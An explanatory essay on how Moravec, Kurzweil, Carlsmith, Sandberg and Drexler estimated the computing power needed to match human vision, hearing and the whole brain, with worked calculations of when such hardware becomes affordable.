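# When computers have enough power to match human perception: estimates for speech and face recognition and the 2020 to 2030 window

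## What does it mean for a computer to have enough power to see or hear like a person?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a machine needs to see and hear as well as a person, and when such a machine will be affordable. The best-known estimates come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on technology. Both estimated how many calculations per second would match the whole human brain, then used the falling price of computers to predict when that much power would be affordable, roughly between 2020 and 2030. Seeing and hearing use only part of the brain, so by the same reasoning a computer with enough power for perception alone should become affordable years earlier.

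### Counting operations

A computer works through a very long series of small steps, called instructions. One instruction might fetch a number from memory, add two numbers or move a result. The older estimates measure computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Newer ones use FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. These operations are additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on numbers stored as a string of digits with an exponent, much as in scientific notation.

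Both units are crude. A MIPS rating averages over many kinds of instruction, some quick and some slow, so it depends on the machine's design and the work it is doing. Richardson (1987), in *MIPS*, a paper written for NASA, defended the unit for planning purposes because published ratings tracked tested performance well among similar machines with similar workloads. Richardson advised suspicion when the unit was used across an undefined range of computers, and thought FLOP/s open to the same objection. Comparisons with the brain use the units across that sort of range. A single rating can mislead even for one machine. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, because of its special-purpose chips, and at about a thousand MIPS for anything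 else.

Converting between MIPS and FLOP/s adds further error. Moravec's figure for the whole brain is 100 million MIPS, which would be 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at one floating point operation per instruction. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, instead used a relation fitted to past computers and got about 3 × 10¹³. Grace accepted the discrepancy because the price of computing was then falling tenfold about every four years, so a factor of three amounted to only about two years of price decline. That is fair for a typical machine, but the ratio between the two units varies by a factor of a hundred or more from one computer to another, and at the same rate a factor of a hundred amounts to eight years.

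A computer also needs enough memory and enough capacity to move data around, as well as speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review written for the funder Open Philanthropy, counts FLOP/s and assumes that memory and data movement are adequate, which may not be true in practice. Carlsmith recounts that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in a simulated brain, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

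### Compute parity and performance parity

A computer can "match" human perception in two senses. *Compute parity* is the point at which a computer of a stated price performs as many useful operations per second as researchers estimate that a brain, or part of one, needs. That estimated number is the *requirement*. *Performance parity* is the point at which a machine does a stated perceptual task, such as transcribing telephone calls, as accurately as people do on a stated test. An engineer can check for performance parity by running the test, but any claim of compute parity depends on an estimate of what the brain does.

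A computer can have as much power as a brain without being able to do what the brain does, and the reverse is also possible. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. If each neuron takes a million FLOP/s to model, the top of the range that Carlsmith allows for a neuron's "decision" whether to fire, the whole worm takes about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. A graphics chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020 could do up to 10¹⁴, several hundred thousand times as much. Yet at that date nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions, because nobody knew which computations to run. Deep Blue is an example of the reverse, at least in chess, since it beat the best human player with a thirtieth of the power that Moravec assigned to a human brain.

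The words "on a stated test" matter too. Some programs sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people do, as Carlsmith (2020) notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, but they make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. People also recognise far more than a thousand kinds of thing, and Carlsmith was unsure how to put a limit on the number.

### Running a system and training it

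Most modern perception programs are neural networks, large webs of simple arithmetic whose settings come from examples rather than from a programmer. These programs use computation at two stages. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to produce the system. *Running compute* is the number of operations the finished system uses on one image or one second of sound.

Carlsmith illustrates the gap with ResNet-152, a network that classifies images. It uses about 10¹⁰ operations on an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The second number follows from the first, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the working:

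- One image takes 11.4 billion steps, each of them a multiplication joined to an addition. Counted separately, that is 22.8 billion operations.
- In training, the network processes the image and then works backwards through its own arithmetic to adjust its settings, which triples the cost.
- The training set held 1.2 million images, and the network went through all of them 128 times.

Multiplied together, these come to just over 10¹⁹. (The "billion" is partly rounding. With additions and multiplications counted separately on both sides, training cost about 460 million times as much as classifying one image.)

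A computer that performs 10¹⁰ operations per second, and wastes none of them, can classify one image per second with the trained network, but would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to train it. Moravec predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning, and that the results could then be copied into any number of cheap robots. A computer 1,000 times faster than the one in this example would finish the training in under twelve days.

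Moravec's and Kurzweil's requirements are for the computing power needed to run a system. Carlsmith objects to dating AI by these requirements alone, because somebody must also have the hardware and data to train the system. But training happens once and any number of copies can share its cost, so a laboratory can sensibly spend far more on training than a customer would spend on a machine to run the trained system.

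### From a requirement to a date

Every dated estimate of compute parity combines a requirement with a price trend and a budget. Written out, the calculation is:

**date = start year + doubling time × log₂(requirement ÷ (budget × operations per second per dollar in the start year))**

The start year is any year for which computer prices are known, and the budget is what a buyer will pay for the machine. Multiplying the budget by the operations per second that one dollar bought in the start year gives the speed of the machine the buyer could have had then. Dividing the requirement by that speed gives the factor by which the machine was too slow. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the number of doublings needed, so a machine eight times too slow is three doublings short. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time, which is the number of years it takes for the operations per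 second bought by one dollar to double, gives the number of years needed.

In an invented example, a dollar in 1990 buys a million operations per second, the budget is $1,000, and the task requires a trillion operations per second. A $1,000 computer therefore performs a billion operations per second, a thousandth of what the task requires. Closing that gap takes about ten doublings, so if price-performance doubles every two years, a $1,000 computer becomes powerful enough in about 2010.

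| What changes in the toy case | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2010 |
| Requirement ten times higher | about 2017 |
| Doubling time of one year instead of two | 2000 |
| Budget of $1 million instead of $1,000 | 1990 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the requirement, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by less than seven years. The formula multiplies that logarithm by the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the date lies. Moravec reported that the doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about one year in the late 1990s, so a forecaster who uses the formula has to choose one figure or let it vary.

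The budget is the least technical of the inputs, and people who agree on everything else can differ over it by a factor of a thousand. Moravec chose $1,000, arguing that machines with human-like performance make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. Grace expected somebody to build one by the time the hardware cost $1 million, and that difference alone moved the date by a bit over a decade. AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, later derived a budget from wages. It calculated that hardware lasting about three years could cost $2.6 million and be no more expensive than a person at roughly $100 an hour, assuming the machine is busy 24 hours a day.

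Research budgets also change as computer prices fall. By Moravec's account, general computer power grew a hundred thousand fold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990 because laboratories had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000. A forecaster in 1960 who predicted prices perfectly but assumed a fixed budget would have greatly overestimated the computing power AI researchers had in 1990.

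### Why the eye and the ear served as the yardstick

For most of the brain, neuroscientists cannot say what task a given circuit performs, let alone how many operations would reproduce it. The main exception is the outer parts of the senses. Experimenters can reach the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and its function is fairly clear. It takes in an image and passes on information about edges and movement. Hearing offered a similar basis for estimates. Carlsmith notes that one of Kurzweil's estimates starts from the work of Lloyd Watts and colleagues, who had built working simulations of regions of the human auditory system.

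The other half of the comparison came from engineering. By the 1990s robot-vision programs had been detecting edges and movement in video for years, so Moravec could count the instructions they used and estimate that matching the retina's work would take about 1,000 MIPS. Robot vision, unlike story understanding, also had a record of what programs could do at each level of computer power. A machine with 1 MIPS could follow a white line on a mottled background, 10 MIPS could track complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and 100 MIPS could keep a vehicle on a moderately unpredictable road.

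Moravec also looked at perception because a shortage of computing power would be most apparent there. Some AI researchers held that computers were already fast enough and that only ideas were lacking. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec allowed that this might seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears handle megabytes of raw data every second, enough by itself to overwhelm the computers of the time. However, the computing power required depends on how much work a program must do on the data, which the volume of data alone does not determine.

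### A sufficient budget and the smallest one

A correct count of the brain's computation would show how much computing power is enough to match it, but not how much less might also be enough. Carlsmith compares this to wondering whether there are enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, when the only known bridge of the kind contains 100,000. That many bricks are enough, but fewer might do, because the old bridge's builders may have been wasteful or worked under constraints that no longer apply. Similarly, a brain has to grow from a single cell, run on very little energy and use slow, unreliable parts, and a computer does not.

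Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith avoids asking how much is "equivalent" to the brain because that question has no clear answer until one says what the computer is supposed to do, just as one can't say how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge without saying what the bricks are for. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the whole brain.

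Carlsmith shows how far off such an estimate could be by trying the method on a computer chip whose speed is known. The V100, the $10,000 graphics chip from the worm example, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. In the toy case above, an error of that size would put the date about 35 years too late. An investigator could also leave out some process in the tissue that turns out to matter, and then the budget would be too small.

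If the formula uses enough computing power for the task, it gives a year by which hardware at the chosen price should no longer be the obstacle, provided the price trend holds. A method that needs less computing power would match human performance sooner, but without a working method, parity would be delayed indefinitely. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. For those tasks, an estimate based on the brain would be near the minimum computing power needed. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. Even if Christiano is right, his argument does not cover recognising a word or a face, which uses only part of the brain.

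## How is the work of the human eye turned into a number?

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec was trying to make a computer drive a small vehicle around obstacles using pictures from a television camera. The computer needed several minutes for each picture, so testing a change to the program could take hours. He decided that the machine was hopelessly underpowered and tried to estimate how much more power it needed.

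His main method was to count the instructions that vision programs needed and scale that count up to a larger part of the brain. The method hardly changed over the next twenty years, and most of the argument since has been about the scaling step.

### A thousand operations on every image

He set out the first version in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) and revised it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). Neurons in and near the retina do simple, local jobs, such as picking out edges or movement, and they do the same job all over the image. A programmer can imitate them by running one short routine at every point of a picture. Moravec treated seeing as a stack of such routines and needed three numbers:

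- The optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres, so he gave each image a million points.
- He took the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight, to be a thousand times as deep as the neurons that apply one simple operation. Each image therefore goes through a thousand operations.
- The eye handles about ten images a second.

Together these make 10,000 operations a second, each of them covering a million points.

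Moravec compared the eye with the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, which had cost about half a million dollars when new. He timed it on one of the simplest operations, which subtracts from each point the average brightness of its surroundings. Even with tight, hand-written code, the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to process a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture is 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds. To do 10,000 such operations every second, the PDP-10 would have had to be 1.6 million times faster.

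A program can skip operations in parts of the picture where they aren't needed, so Moravec then divided by ten and rounded the result down to 100,000.

The least certain number here is the thousand, which Moravec stated without giving a measurement, and the answer is proportional to it. He also assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina. The result also depends on how the machines are programmed and wired. Moravec wrote that programs in Lisp, a more convenient but slower language, would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s, while rewiring a few machines for this one job might cut the number to very few, "perhaps only one".

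A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second, so his range comes to 100,000 to 1.6 million MIPS for vision alone. He later gave a figure of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, which implies that a computer with enough power for vision should become affordable six to ten doublings of price-performance before one that matches the whole brain.

In the same essays, Moravec also estimated the computing power of the whole nervous system by a method that ignores what the neurons are for. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to switch a thousand times a second. That allows 40 × 10¹² changes of state, or bits, per second. For the PDP-10, he counted the different states the machine could reach. In one microsecond it could carry out any of 2⁵ instructions, on any of 2⁴ internal registers and 2¹⁸ memory locations, which makes 27 bits per microsecond.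 Many of those instructions give the same result in whatever order they run, so he cut the rate from 27 million bits per second to 8.5 million.

He called the brain's advantage "about a million", though his figures give nearly five million. He also presented this as a second way to derive the factor he had found for vision. The two estimates do not really confirm each other, because one is for sight and the other is for the entire nervous system. If sight alone took 1.6 million PDP-10s, the whole brain should need many more.

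### A thousand MIPS for the retina

In the 1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988) and dropped the guess about a thousand layers. He started instead from the known functions of the retina and the computer-vision steps that roughly match them, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts. His 1998 paper gives the full calculation.

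The retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals to bipolar cells, and these pass them on to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The other two kinds, horizontal and amacrine cells, carry signals sideways. By the time a signal leaves the eye it no longer reports plain brightness. Each of the million ganglion cells reports a difference in brightness across its own patch of the image, or a change over time. Moravec counted each report as one detection of an edge or a movement, and robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one of those:

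**1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS**

Moravec's own earlier timing provides a check on the figure of 100 instructions. A PDP-10 that runs a million instructions a second and takes 160 seconds to process a million points spends 160 instructions on each point. One layer of the 1976 stack would therefore need 1,600 MIPS, close to the later figure for the retina, so the old estimate for vision amounts to a thousand stacked retinas. A later Moravec essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, says a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, which would make the total a few times larger. Barak Pearlmutter, an expert Carlsmith interviewed, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate.

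The rate of ten images a second is less certain. According to Carlsmith, Moravec chose it because people cannot tell separate frames apart when they come faster than that. But Moravec acknowledged that people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar estimate using the same 100 steps per detection but 100 repetitions a second. His result for the retina was 10¹⁰ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure.

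Moravec also estimated the computing power needed for vision tasks harder than road-following, which he put at 100 MIPS. Judging from several stereo-vision programs, including his own, he estimated that a robot with 1,000 MIPS could keep a rough three-dimensional sense of the space around it. With 10,000 MIPS, he thought, it could find solid objects in a cluttered heap. Nobody had run that task at full speed, but existing programs took about an hour at 10 MIPS, which would be three or four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

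These examples support the idea that vision programs become more capable as computers get faster, but they don't closely fit Moravec's figure for the retina. A road-following program ran on a tenth of the computing power he assigned to the retina, even though the retina alone cannot follow a road. The program needed less power because it looked for a few useful features and ignored most of the image. Many practical tasks take less computation than reproducing the retina's full output. The examples also stop at 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, so they can't be used to test his next step, which was to scale the retina figure up to the whole brain.

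### Scaling up from the retina to the brain

To extend his estimate from the retina to the whole brain, Moravec needed a *scaling factor*, the number of retinas' worth of computing the brain does. He assumed, as he explained in *Ripples and Puddles*, that although most of the brain is still mysterious, its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

By his later account, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons in 1988 and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second for the brain, 10,000 times the retina's 10⁹. The counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, which would lead to 10¹². Merkle put the number of neurons in the brain between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so a factor of 10,000 was at the top of the range. Moravec may also have made some allowance for size, since the 1988 book, as Carlsmith quotes it, already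 described retinal neurons as "smaller and more tightly packed than average".

By 1998 he had switched to scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain fills about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 100 million MIPS. He argued that two small neurons can evolve as easily as one twice as large, because they need the same materials and energy. Brains should therefore have evolved to do the most useful computation per cubic millimetre, whatever the number of cells. A single neuron with 10,000 connections might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 connections each.

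The change greatly affects the estimated computing power per neuron. In the retina, 10⁹ instructions per second spread over 100 million neurons come to 10 per neuron. In the brain, 10¹⁴ spread over 100 billion come to 1,000. Moravec conceded that even 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

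Using volume also has a practical weakness, because estimates of the retina's size differ. The 1998 paper describes a sheet less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* has a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which gives nearly 50,000 if the patch is round. Carlsmith found a later version in which Moravec puts the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, making the brain about 75,000 times heavier, and rounds this up to 100,000. Carlsmith also cites Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds circuits modelled on biology, for a retina of 0.4 grams, twenty times as heavy. That makes the factor about 4,000, so the brain needs 4 × 10¹² operations a second. Moravec raised his estimate tenfold by switching from neurons to volume, but with Sarpeshkar's figure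 the switch would have lowered it.

He was open about how shaky the step was. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* calls it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec also looked to chess to support his estimate of the brain's power, which he had based on the retina. Deep Blue, at 3 million MIPS, had a thirtieth of the power he estimated for the brain, yet it and Kasparov were nearly equal in skill. If that estimate is right, Kasparov was applying his brain to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. Moravec thought this plausible for a brain that did not evolve to play chess, and took it as support for his estimate.

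Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. If the brain were worth 10 billion MIPS, his efficiency would have been one part in 3,000, which sounds about as plausible. Moravec's own paper implies a far lower efficiency for general-purpose calculation. It puts a person's capacity for this at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which is below one part in 10¹⁴ of his figure for the brain. Chess comes more naturally to people than long arithmetic does, but no one can say by how much. The chess comparison therefore rules out very little, though it does count against a brain figure far below 3 million MIPS, provided that Deep Blue's program was not wasting most of its power.

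### Sandberg's objections

The journal that published the 1998 paper also published comments by Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others, with Moravec's replies, as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Hanson asked whether computing power was what limited AI. Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, challenged the brain estimate.

Sandberg thought the retina was a poor sample of brain tissue because it is highly optimised for one job and has a fairly uniform structure. It also has to be flat to work, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network and may do much more computing for its size. He thought the two tissues differed too much to scale by volume, so he preferred to compare neuron counts. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that the estimate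 of 100 million MIPS for the brain might be 10 to 100 times too small.

This conclusion is backwards. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is only 1% to 10% of Moravec's figure. Sandberg's own neuron count therefore implies that Moravec's estimate was too high. Moravec did not mention the error in his reply.

Sandberg's other argument does lead to a higher number. It starts from the cortex and counts spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal:

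- The cortex has about 30 billion cells, which seem to work in columns of around 100, so there are roughly 10⁸ columns.
- Each column connects to about 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links.
- Each link carries about 100 spikes a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ spikes.
- At one instruction per spike, the cortex needs 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec granted that the retina is untypical, and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with equally convincing counterparts in computing. He thought his estimate for the whole brain could be too high or too low as a result. Sight matters so much to survival, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But evolution may also have found better designs in parts of the brain without those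 constraints, which would make it too low.

He was less willing to count spikes. He argued that the amount of switching needed to get a result depends heavily on how a system is built, and that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". The chip example from the previous section supports his argument, since counting its transistor switches overstated its power by a factor of 200,000. But the argument also invalidates his own 1976 estimate for the whole brain, which counted the possible switchings of 40 billion neurons.

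Sandberg's figure is also sensitive to the rate of 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith, working from later neuroscience, assumes that a connection between two neurons carries an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, and doubts that the average is anywhere near 100. If each of Sandberg's links behaves like one such connection, his method gives 10 million to 100 million MIPS. The upper figure equals Moravec's, but this is partly luck, because one instruction per spike was also a guess.

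### What else the retina does

All these estimates treat the retina as a detector of edges and motion, but biologists have since found that it does much more. Some ganglion cells fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which makes up for the delay in the eye's slow receptors. Others fire only when an object moves differently from its background, and not when an eye movement shifts the whole scene. Carlsmith adds that the retina adjusts to changes in lighting and can signal that an expected flash did not occur.

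A longer list of functions need not mean a much larger requirement. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, argues that one fairly simple circuit, with different settings, accounts for most of them. In the basic version of the model, the response of a ganglion cell is:

**response = sum over bipolar cells of [weight × N(filtered light)]**

Each bipolar cell adds up the light that has recently fallen on its patch, counting some points and moments positively and others negatively. The function N then, roughly, passes on the positive results and blocks the negative ones. The ganglion cell takes a weighted sum of what gets through. Because of N, the model can in principle compute any function of the light pattern, given suitable weights and filters, rather than just a weighted sum of the light. To account for some effects, such as the response to an object moving against its background,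 the model needs a further term for the amacrine cells.

Meister counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own settings, but gives no total for the arithmetic. The operations are multiplications, additions and a simple cut-off, much like those Moravec's robots used to find edges. Meister also represents each neuron by a single level of activity, whereas the most detailed simulations divide one neuron into hundreds of compartments. If Meister's model is right, Moravec's estimate of 100 instructions per detection may be several times too low, but the model gives little reason to multiply it by ten thousand.

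### Networks that predict the retina's output

Estimates based on neural networks trained to predict exactly when ganglion cells will fire are much higher. Simple models do worst on the scenes that eyes normally see. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review of this research, two stages of processing can usually capture the response to a still photograph flashed before the eye, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three. Deep neural networks now predict these responses best, though researchers struggle to explain what the networks compute.

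Carlsmith calculated how much computation two of these models need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one of them in 2019 from recordings of salamander retinas. It has three layers and takes images of 50 by 50 pixels. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses. This is close to the practical ceiling, which is about 0.8 because the cells don't respond identically every time. Predicting one cell's responses for one second takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ floating point operations.

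Nearly all of that work happens in the early layers, which every cell can share, so the computation per cell depends on how many cells share them. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and each then needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. With 2,500 cells, one for every point of the picture, each needs about 10⁷. Carlsmith multiplied the lower figure by a million ganglion cells to get 10¹³ FLOP/s for the human retina. The higher figure would have given 2 × 10¹⁵. Carlsmith admitted to having no clear basis for choosing the number of cells, though this choice alone changes the estimate by a factor of 200.

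Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells, which are a better guide to human ones. Their network carries information forward from one moment to the next and captured about 80% of the variation that any model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that the network uses about 10⁵ operations for each 0.83-millisecond step, or 10⁸ FLOP/s. If every ganglion cell required a separate network, the retina would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This assumption raises the estimate, because Batty and colleagues designed the network so that cells could share parts of it.

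Moravec had allowed each ganglion cell 1,000 instructions a second. The networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as many, and the gap carries through to the brain. Carlsmith multiplied all three retina figures by a range of scaling factors:

| Basis for scaling | Scaling factor | Brain, from Moravec's 10⁹ | Brain, from the salamander network's 10¹³ | Brain, from the primate network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
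| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Connections between neurons | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

Moravec's retina estimate implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, and the network models of the retina imply between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. The highest figure is 100 million times the lowest, a difference of nearly 27 doublings. The choice of scaling factor accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the choice of retina model accounts for the remaining factor of 100,000.

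Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina to the brain. One of them, Meister, did not think the retina was especially simple compared with other neural circuits. But the retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, and its signals run mostly one way, while the cortex has many loops. Carlsmith thought the first difference was especially important, because learning may require extra computation that retina models don't include.

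Even so, Carlsmith treated the network figures as only weak evidence for a high requirement. Researchers chose the networks' sizes for convenience and accuracy, and nobody had shown how small a network could be and still predict as well. A network that sorts 224-by-224-pixel colour photographs into a thousand categories, ten times a second, uses about half as much computation as the salamander network does for its 50-by-50-pixel pictures. To sort the photographs, it must find edges and then do much that no retina can do.

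Neither retina network reproduces everything a retina does. Both were trained on a narrow range of small black-and-white images, and neither adjusts to changing light. Newer work does not always add new recordings. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025), for instance, reuses the salamander recordings from the 2019 study.

Another difference is that the networks have to reproduce the firing of individual cells, including details that the rest of the brain may ignore. Moravec's program had to produce only the useful result, a report of where the edges and movements are. An artificial retina could show how much of the firing pattern a person needs in order to see, if engineers could connect one properly to the optic nerve. Meister told Carlsmith that the difficulty of making this connection, not the computing, has held such devices back.

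## What do estimates based on hearing, the visual cortex and trained networks give?

The retina does only the first part of seeing. To recognise a face or follow a conversation, people also need the cortex, so later writers looked for programs that do some of the cortex's work. Their calculation has the same form as Moravec's:

**whole-brain requirement = operations per second the program uses ÷ share of the brain that does the same job**

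Anyone with the program can count its operations, but the share of the brain that does the same job is much harder to estimate, because no part of the cortex does exactly that job and nothing else.

### Kurzweil's estimate from hearing

Kurzweil applied this method to hearing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), starting from Lloyd Watts's simulations of auditory regions. One use of Watts's software was to separate the voices in an audio conference and give each speaker a position. People judge the direction of a sound partly from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. The software measured the same kind of delay between separate sound sensors and combined it with pitch and cues in the speech itself.

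Kurzweil then reasoned as follows:

- Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second.
- The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons.
- The whole brain is therefore up to 1,000 times as large as these regions, which gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

Because of the words "at least", this figure is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. If the regions held 1% of the neurons, the same calculation would give 10¹³. The figure could also be too low, since those regions presumably do more than locate sounds, and a program that did all their work would need more than 10¹¹.

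Kurzweil had some evidence that models of this type behave like human hearing. In a talk, he described a simulation of 15 auditory regions that gave results very similar to people's in psychoacoustic tests, which measure how listeners perceive sounds. These results show only that the simulation had enough computing power for the tested abilities. Moravec had no such test for his comparison between robot vision and the retina.

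Like Moravec, he thought a program could perform a brain region's function without copying its neurons. He pointed to implants then being tested that control insulin levels as a pancreas does, without simulating each of its cells. However, the designers of those implants already knew the pancreas's function.

### The cerebellum and the choice of 10¹⁶

Kurzweil's other new estimate came from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a region of it containing 10⁴ neurons, using about 10⁸ calculations per second. That is 10⁴ calculations per second for each neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the whole brain's 10¹¹ neurons.

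Neuron size matters here, as it did for the retina. Carlsmith notes that the cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass. If each of its 69 billion neurons requires 10⁴ calculations per second, the cerebellum requires about 7 × 10¹⁴. Scaling by mass gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

Kurzweil set these two results beside Moravec's 10¹⁴ and took their agreement as support for the method. But they agree only because he scaled the retina by weight and the other two by neuron count. If all three are scaled by neuron count, the retina-based estimate is 10¹² to 10¹³, and the three estimates differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

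For his forecasts, he chose 10¹⁶, ten times the highest of the three estimates, because research on how the brain works was at an early stage. The extra factor of ten is a safety margin that isn't based on a calculation.

He gave a separate figure of 10¹⁹ for "uploading", which means copying a particular person's memories and personality. That would require a model of individual neurons and connections. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection could pass on a signal every five milliseconds. This gives roughly 10¹⁶ signals per second, and he allowed 1,000 calculations for each. The calculation assumes that every connection constantly passes on 200 signals a second, whereas Carlsmith's average is 0.1 to 1.

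A machine that only has to locate sounds needs Watts's estimate of 10¹¹ calculations per second rather than any of these brain totals. That is 100,000 times less than the 10¹⁶ Kurzweil planned on, a difference of nearly 17 doublings.

### Drexler's comparison

By the late 2010s, trained networks could transcribe speech, sort photographs and translate text, so there were many more programs to compare with the brain. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler used these programs to ask whether a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's capacity. He chose that figure because a machine with about that much power cost $150,000 in 2017.

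Drexler wanted to avoid deciding how many operations a nerve signal is worth. He therefore compared machines only with machines and brains only with brains. For each task he worked out what fraction of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine a network would occupy, and estimated what fraction of the brain's activity the same task would take up. Then:

**machine's capacity in brains = fraction of the brain ÷ fraction of the machine**

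Drexler's speech example uses Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker, which is a millionth of the machine's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Drexler estimated that the parts of the cortex relevant to hearing and language make up more than 1% of the brain, and he assumed that transcription uses a tenth of that, or a thousandth of the brain. If a millionth of the machine can do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the whole machine would have the capacity of 1,000 brains, and one brain would need 10¹² FLOP/s.

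For vision, Drexler used Inception, a family of Google networks that sort images into 1,000 classes. Such a network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images per second. The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain, and he assumed that Inception's task would require about 1% of it. His third case was Google's translation system, working at one sentence per second.

| Task | Running compute (FLOP/s) | Fraction of the 10¹⁵ machine | Assumed fraction of the brain | Machine's capacity in brains | Implied whole brain (FLOP/s) |
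|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Sorting images | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Translating text | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 | 10¹³ |

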